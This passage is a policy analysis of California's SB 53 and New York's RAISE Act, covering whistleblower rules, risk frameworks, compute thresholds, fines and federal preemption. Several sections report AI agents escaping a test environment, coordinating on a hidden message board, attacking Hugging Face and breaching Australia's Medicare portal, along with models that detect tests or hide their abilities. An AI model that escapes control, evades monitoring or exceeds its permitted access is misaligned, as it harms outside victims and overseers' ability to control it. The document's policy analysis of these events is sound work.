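Unlike the RAISE Act, California's law protects whistleblowers. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), forbids developers to punish employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. Other employees, such as a programmer who notices a leaky test network, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

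### What the public can see

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's main duties apply to five to eight companies. Most of them already published safety frameworks and reports on new models before the law required it, so these documents are weak evidence of the law's effect.

The clearest new document is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. OpenAI promised in it to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework added loss of control, which is not a category in OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework. California's law may not have prompted the change, though, because the same four dangers appear in the European Union's code of practice.

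Incident reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The law has helped outsiders hold a company to its promises. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The group said OpenAI's own framework called for special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that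 OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

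Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way, but that remains untested.

In September, the Midas Project made a simpler complaint, that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of its three major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework. Astra received that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But the assessments did not cover loss of control, although OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

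OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. Neither statement explains why the tiers are missing. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, that summary should presumably include them. If it didn't assign them, it seems to have broken its own promise. OpenAI could still argue that a summary need not name the tiers, or that a particular model was too small for the law to cover.

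The complaint is therefore fairly strong, but the possible penalty is small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 80 minutes.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

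### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment where the company was testing experimental models and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Bonta later filed against OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and that it deliberately leaves out some of its usual safeguards when it tests models.

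State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 defines an incident the same way the RAISE Act does, so a loss of control that hurts nobody does not count. The agents had coordinated on a hidden message board, but that would count as deception only if they had used it against OpenAI's own controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

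OpenAI also didn't have to publish a safety report on the models before testing them. That duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others, and these models were still inside the company.

In August OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for better protection against models that evade a developer's internal security.

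Constantin says OpenAI once fought SB 53, while Brookings reports that OpenAI did not oppose the law but wanted federal rules to take precedence. In either case, OpenAI was asking for a stricter rule than the one it had.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, where an agent reached non-public files. It would probably not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data. The monitoring requirement may be the more useful part of the proposal, because OpenAI did not notice this attack on its own.

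A broader reporting rule might not have made this attack public sooner. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and SB 53 would have given it 15 days to tell the state. A broader rule would have helped more with incidents that no victim noticed.

According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. Wiener has a good case, at least on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's first RAISE bill had almost the same rule. SB 1047's safety duties also began before training, so they would have applied to the kind of early testing that OpenAI now wants the law to cover, though nobody can say whether they would have prevented the attack.

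### The attorney general turns to older laws

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and the title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

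One likely reason is that the older laws offer more remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, but a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to stop causing it. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that Bonta wants such an order as well as money. SB 53 could still help the case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires it to follow the ones it has published.

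Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. If Bonta's account is right, the state is using a lawsuit to get information that a broader reporting rule would have required OpenAI to provide routinely.

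Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days of OpenAI. But that doesn't excuse OpenAI if it was careless, and an industry-wide problem is a reason for a rule that covers every developer. A lawsuit against one company can take years, and the others may not know what the court expects of them until it ends.

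Florida is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, but its attorney general filed a similar suit against OpenAI in June. So states can sue AI companies without a special statute, though it may be harder to find out what went wrong without one.

### Models that fall below the threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same threshold. In his veto, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

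Brookings is almost certainly wrong to say that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the computing power in use at the time. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, a fifth of the threshold, and that xAI's Grok 3 passed it in early 2025. The problem now is that developers have become so efficient that they can build some of the most capable models without reaching the threshold.

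The best evidence of this is Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below the threshold, many by a wide margin. Both laws count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include the training that follows the first stage.

The legal count could still be higher than a company's own figure when a model is made by further training an earlier one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later improves it with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved model is a frontier model, even though neither round of training reached the threshold alone. If the developer instead uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a new model on the old one's output, only those operations count toward the new model's total.

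Falling below the threshold does not free a company from the whole law. If it has trained, or even started training, one frontier model, it remains a frontier developer. If it also has enough revenue to count as a large one, these are its duties for a smaller model:

| Duty | Does it apply to a model at or below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company still needs one, but it need not cover this model |
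| Publish a report at release | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though California encourages it |
| Avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk from the model | No |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Yes |
| Register and pay fees (New York only) | Yes, because this depends on the company |

A company that has never started training a frontier model has none of these duties, however capable its models are.

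SB 53's whistleblower protection still applies because it refers to "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models of any size. A legislature could close much of the gap by using the same term in the law's other duties, but large developers would then have to write risk reports even for small models that run on a phone.

Anthropic can keep publishing reports about its smaller models voluntarily, but if it stopped or left something out, the attorney general would have little basis for a fine. Brookings mentions a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold. Anthropic's figures aren't proof that it did this, because using less computing power also saves money, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

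A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that better methods have since made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and the law would no longer cover such a model if training became any more efficient.

Outsiders find it especially hard to tell whether the law covers a company's unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Anthropic disclosed three such models, from August, September and November. The November model is considerably more capable than the company's best released model. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from using such models internally only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the public would not see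 those summaries.

No replacement for the threshold is clearly better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't cover the second stage, in which a model learns skills such as programming, so a developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing its score. Tests of dangerous abilities more directly measure what lawmakers care about, but some models can detect when they are being tested.

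California has a procedure for updating its definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The changes would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

### Too narrow, too new, or a failure

Two think tanks published assessments in the autumn of 2026, and both support the law's general approach. AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but focuses more on what is missing. It recommends that California ensure developers report enough about serious incidents, strengthen independent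 evaluation, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Some of the people behind the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely disinterested.

Carnegie describes the law as trusting companies to choose their own safety measures while public bodies verify what they say. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services reports, but no inspectors and no power to test a model. The attorney general can demand documents, but Bonta's complaint suggests that this can be slow.

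Neither assessment can show whether SB 53 has made a disaster less likely, and one year is too short to tell. Whether the law applied to what went wrong is a more useful question. The reporting rule did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is evidence that the legislature drew the rule too narrowly, not that companies ignored it. The law also doesn't cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is further evidence that it was drawn too narrowly. A new law with wider definitions could fix both problems while keeping the same approach.

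If the law required OpenAI to publish the missing risk tiers and the state did nothing, that would be a real failure. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety measures, so it adds little to the voluntary system it replaced if nobody enforces their promises. Bonta may be investigating in private, and three months is not long for a case of this kind. These excuses will be much weaker if another year passes without a fine or at least a public explanation of why OpenAI's reports were adequate.

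If the state's first summary of incident reports shows a total of zero, that could mean that the industry had a safe year, that companies hid incidents, or that almost nothing met the law's definition of an incident. The last explanation would be the most likely, since OpenAI has reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing.

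## Was the RAISE Act the right law, and was a state the right body to pass it?

The first year of California's law suggests that New York's RAISE Act will fail to catch some dangerous models and many near misses. Most published arguments about the Act predate this evidence. They date from 2025 and concern the June bill, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk. The final Act has no such ban, so some of these arguments no longer apply and others apply more strongly.

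### Vague terms and missing auditors

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, objected in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) that nobody could say what counted as "reasonable protections" or an "unreasonable risk". He argued that researchers had proposed many safety measures without agreeing on any, so the first judges to hear a case would have had to choose among them. State judges get little training in AI, so they might have made mistakes that later courts repeated. He also thought developers would have protected themselves by writing ever longer test reports.

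The advocacy group Encode, which campaigned for the bill, replied that many laws use terms like "unreasonable risk" and that detailed technical rules would soon become outdated. That is a fair defence of flexible wording, but developers still can't tell from it whether they may release a particular model.

The final Act avoids most of this problem, because a court will mainly have to decide whether a company followed its own framework. But the framework can be vague too. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its promises in California, OpenAI replied that its own wording was ambiguous.

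Frazier also thought there were too few qualified people to carry out the yearly independent audits that the bill required, but the version that passed requires none. His article came out on 3 June 2025. According to Open States, a website that tracks state legislation, the Senate printed one amended version that day and another on 9 June, three days before the vote. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* also says that the law requires an independent review, and it gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people hurt, when the bill's figure was 100. The same article cites Jack Clark of Anthropic among those who found the bill too broad and vague. His criticism is harder to dismiss because Anthropic generally supports regulation.

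The supply of auditors does matter in Illinois, where SB 315 requires independent audits. No other American jurisdiction requires them, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies. If the Illinois law covers about as many, a few competent teams could do the audits.

### Who would enforce it, and against whom

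Frazier warned that a short-staffed attorney general might target the smallest labs because they have weaker legal teams. A $10 million fine could also destroy a small lab, while a very large company might treat it as a routine expense. Supporters answered that the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. But a start-up can spend that much of its investors' money before it has any revenue, and a large fine could still ruin it.

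Small labs face no penalties under the final Act, because the attorney general can seek them only from developers with revenue above $500 million. But the Act also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their former size, which strengthens the complaint that they are too small to deter the largest developers.

Frazier's doubts about the state's expertise also apply to the final Act. New York has tried to answer them with its new office, DIGIT, and the attorney general's AI unit, ASSET (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026). It has also started a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in funding (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there to help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*,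 2026).

The centre is probably the best of these answers, because academics can work on the problem without leaving research for a government job. They can test released models as any customer could, but the Act gives them no right to examine unreleased models.

### Should the law regulate models at all?

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Rinehart (2025) argued that the bill regulated the wrong thing. Building a biological weapon takes dangerous materials as well as advice, so Rinehart thought the state should control the materials. Rinehart added that even a model trained to refuse requests for such advice is easy to misuse, and that companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring systems outside the model.

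Controls on materials are a good idea, but they do nothing about hacking, which requires only a computer. The June bill also did not require safeguards to be inside the model, so a good filter could have satisfied it. Encode adds that the state can punish misuse as well as regulate developers, and that punishment after a biological attack would come too late for the victims.

Rinehart also worried about the cost of complying. He used several leading AI models to read the bill and estimate the hours needed. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million a company had to spend on computing before the bill applied to it. Estimates from AI models are weak evidence, and Rinehart stressed how widely these varied. But even if the true cost were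 ten times the highest estimate, it would be less than 6% of that spending.

Rinehart's article appeared the day before the bill passed, but it describes audits, whistleblower protections and fines based on computing costs, none of which are in the text that passed. A later AEI report by John Bailey supports the general approach of the enacted laws. The two pieces are compatible because New York's final Act dropped the deployment rule that Rinehart had criticised.

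### Bores and the race to the bottom

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, thought developers needed a law to protect them from competitive pressure to cut testing. His *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* describes a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts testing to three months the next time, then to two, then to one. This corner-cutting game makes self-regulation difficult, and a rule that binds both companies can stop it.

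The June bill would have held both companies to the same vague minimum, because neither could have released a model that created an unreasonable risk. The final Act lets each company set its own minimum. If the rival's framework promises three months of testing, the rival can legally test for three months. The Act only prohibits it from testing for less time than it promised. Publishing the frameworks may still slow the race a little, since customers and journalists can see which company promises less.

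Bores cites New York's cybersecurity law as a precedent. The state set security requirements for financial companies in 2017 and for any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and financial companies did not leave. But data breaches are common and companies must report them, so the attorney general can learn which companies have poor security. AI disasters are too rare to show which AI companies have poor safety practices, and the Act's reporting rules leave out most near misses.

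The precedent is better evidence against the claim that AI companies would leave New York. Moving its offices would not exempt a company anyway unless it also stopped serving New Yorkers, because the Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state.

### Better than what?

Salib (2025) replied to Frazier two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib, a law professor who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, argued that such objections would defeat any law, because every law contains some vague words, every regulator is short of staff, and every fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. In Salib's view, these faults are a reason to reject a bill only if a better one is available. Salib saw no sign of one, since no state had a law against AI catastrophes and the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules.

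Salib was asking the right question, because a law should be compared with the best available alternative. The prediction about Congress has also held up, since Congress had still passed no such law 18 months later. But there was another option besides the June bill and no law. California passed SB 53 that September, and Governor Hochul then used its text to replace New York's bill.

The final Act is harder to judge because California's law already binds most of the same companies. Its value therefore depends on what it adds, which is mainly a faster reporting deadline, compulsory registration and a dedicated office. It would also be a useful backup if California repealed its law or a court struck it down. These benefits are modest, but so is the extra cost to a company that already complies with California's law.

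### What a $1 million fine can deter

The smallest company that the attorney general can penalise has revenue just above $500 million a year. Suppose such a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test each new model before release, but can earn an extra $50 million by skipping the tests and releasing a model early. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of its revenue, so the company would come out $49 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it.

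Later violations cost up to $3 million each. If a court found *n* violations and imposed the maximum for all of them, the total in millions of dollars would be

$$1 + 3(n-1)$$

The total fines exceed $50 million only at the 18th violation. Under the June bill, with fines of $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, they would have passed that amount at the third. Skipping one set of tests might count as only one or two violations, so the larger fines might not have been enough either. Even the European Union's maximum fine, the higher of 3% of revenue or €15 million, would be too small for this company.

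The $50 million figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. It is about five weeks' revenue for the smallest covered company and less than a day's for one that takes in $20 billion a year.

The fine can therefore deter the company only if the company also stands to lose something else by cheating. A court order would be the most direct way to take away the gain. The June bill let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have forced the company to withdraw the model. The final Act's penalty section, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), lists only fines. But New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. Nobody has tested whether a court would apply section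 63(12) to a company that ignored its own AI safety framework.

The final Act also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its fees. This requirement resembles a licence, but a developer can meet it without showing that its model is safe. A company that ignored the requirement for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus the unpaid fees.

Lawsuits could cost the company more. Only the state can sue under the Act, but a person injured by a model could sue for negligence under ordinary law. The company would then have to hand over relevant internal documents, and a jury might see a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness. The Act helps such a plaintiff by making the company put its promises in writing. It exempts incident reports from public records requests but has no provision keeping them out of court. Still, these lawsuits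 require an injury, so a company that doesn't expect an accident won't worry much about them.

Bad publicity can hurt a company even without an accident. It would have to reduce the smallest covered company's profits by almost 10% of a year's revenue to wipe out the remaining $49 million. That could happen if a few large customers left, but an accusation alone may do little. OpenAI made three major releases in the months after the Midas Project's first complaint. An official finding that a company broke the law would probably do more damage, and that damage may be the main value of a fine too small to hurt by itself.

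The company also has to consider whether anyone will find out. New York's attorney general has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Engineers would know if their company had skipped tests it promised in public, so the company could not count on keeping this secret. But a greater chance of a $1 million fine does little to offset a $50 million gain.

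### Does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

Many people who worry about AI think the final Act is too weak. 張 reports that in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google told a New York City Council hearing that they could not promise to hold back every model that had not passed independent safety tests. The Act does not require them to hold back such models. Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone want an international ban on building superhuman systems until somebody can prove them safe, and a published safety framework falls far short of that.

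These critics disagree about whether a weak law is worth supporting. Some hope it will reveal frightening incidents, give officials experience and make legislators more comfortable with stricter rules. Others worry that legislators will decide they have dealt with AI and turn to other issues.

The evidence is mixed on whether a modest first law leads to stronger ones. Illinois adopted the same general approach as California and added compulsory audits within a year. The Montreal Protocol began by halving the use of a few chemicals and eventually controlled more than 90. But Congress passed a weak coal mine safety law in 1952 and did not pass a strong one until 17 years later, after the Farmington explosion.

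Psychologists have studied a similar question about individuals: whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) found mixed results, and the small request sometimes had the opposite effect. The experiments tested individuals, so even a clear result would not have settled how legislatures behave.

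New York shows the risk of supporting a weak law. Its legislature passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53, but Governor Hochul replaced it with text from SB 53. If SB 53 had not existed, she might have written something equally weak or vetoed the bill, but a ready-made text that the industry accepted surely made it easier to weaken the bill. That risk is smaller when no stronger bill has a realistic chance, which is more often the case.

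Some features of the final Act could help it grow. From 2028, DIGIT's yearly report must include any changes it recommends to the Act, and DIGIT can consider new reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. If DIGIT uses these powers to cover near misses, the optimists will have a good example to support their view.

### One state's judgment and everyone's risk

Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein worried in 2024 that one state's view of AI risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole" (quoted in Salib). In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer more bluntly accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on everybody else.

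A sound economic argument supports this complaint. Suppose a rule would prevent $200 million of expected harm across the country but cost developers $300 million. New York has about 6% of the population, so it would get roughly $12 million of the benefit, while most of the cost might fall on companies in California. A New York legislator could therefore support the rule even though it would leave the country worse off. Conversely, if New York companies had to pay for a rule that mostly protected people elsewhere, the state might reject it even though the country would gain.

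The complaint was reasonable against the June bill. A New York court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release, and a developer might have had to change it for the whole country. The complaint is much weaker against the final Act, which lets each company decide how much risk to accept. New Yorkers' opinions may also be common elsewhere. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) cites polls in which about four in five Americans, and nearly as many Californians, wanted safety to come first.

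Opponents also fear a patchwork of conflicting state laws. So far, the frontier AI laws differ but do not conflict. A company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, which is 15 days. State laws would conflict if, for example, one state required developers to publish their weapons tests and another banned this as a security risk. CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts use the same basic approach as the three enacted laws, and Dunne thinks the three were probably coordinated. New York's office can also let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's.

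The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for ordinary uses of AI. The Markup reports that 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws in 2025. A small company that sells hiring software across the country may have to follow many such laws with fewer lawyers than OpenAI has.

Supporters of state laws often say that states can experiment and learn from one another. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three noticeably different bills: one that New York's legislature had passed in June, one proposed in California, and one proposed by a Republican in Michigan. States can learn from each other's laws which reports are useful and which definitions leave gaps.

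Researchers could measure the effect of seat belt laws by comparing deaths in states that had passed them with deaths in states that had not. They will find it much harder to learn which AI law prevents disasters. The same few developers have to obey every state's law at once, so there is no group of unregulated developers to compare them with, and a disaster caused by one of their models might not stay in one state.

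The federal government has a clear advantage in expertise. It has classified knowledge about weapons and can test models for dangers that a state could not safely discuss. Even Bores wrote that Congress should create federal standards and that states must act until it does. Encode expected a long wait, because Congress had passed almost no major technology regulation in more than 20 years.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

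Congress could override New York's Act with a federal law (preemption). In the spring of 2025, House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The attempt failed, partly because people feared losing state laws that protect children and, in Tennessee, country musicians. A second attempt failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department and two other federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to explore withholding grants from states that kept regulating. The Markup calculated that California could lose up to $1.8 billion in broadband funding. The order also called for a model federal law to preempt state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

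An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law, but it has to come from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order can still discourage states by threatening them with lawsuits and lost grants. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring these lawsuits, but by February it had not publicly targeted any state law, according to ML Strategies (2026).

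Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado as the test case. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. A ruling on it might therefore settle little about the RAISE Act, which concerns disasters.

A company would have difficulty overturning the RAISE Act in court by arguing that it burdens business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers must house pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. A free speech argument might have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content. A developer could argue that New York is likewise forcing it to speak on a disputed subject. The state could reply that test results and incident reports are facts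 about a product.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious proposal in Congress for preempting state AI laws. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because it targeted laws on developing AI, it would probably have displaced much of the RAISE Act and SB 53.

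House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The group may be right, but the draft required audits and neither New York nor California does, so the federal duties could have done more for safety than the state laws they would have replaced. The risk was that the audits would prove weak and states could do nothing about it for three years.

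By early December 2026, the push for preemption had weakened. No federal law displaces the RAISE Act, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that none of the three main AI safety bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to keep differing but think a federal standard is now possible. Trump can still veto one, so a successful bill may have to include something he wants, most obviously limits on state laws.

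### What New York and Washington cannot do alone

The American Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so New York cannot negotiate one with China on open-weight models. The federal government can, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Keeping capable models with weak safeguards off the internet will require the countries that build them to agree. A long pause in AI development would also require an agreement, since neither the United States nor China is likely to stop for long if it expects the other to continue.

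Countries could also agree to warn each other. The Australian government did not hear about the breach of its Medicare portal for about three months. Under the RAISE Act, incident reports go to a New York office, which may pass them on to other governments but does not have to.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

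The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement on disclosure, because both the United States and China belong to it. Such an agreement could help in cases like Australia's if it set a deadline and specified who must be told. But G20 agreements are usually not legally binding, and even a binding treaty can do little when nobody has the power to inspect, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

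Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). To protect the ozone layer, the United States instead acted at home first, banning most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Its negotiators were therefore asking other countries to accept limits that American companies had already partly accepted.
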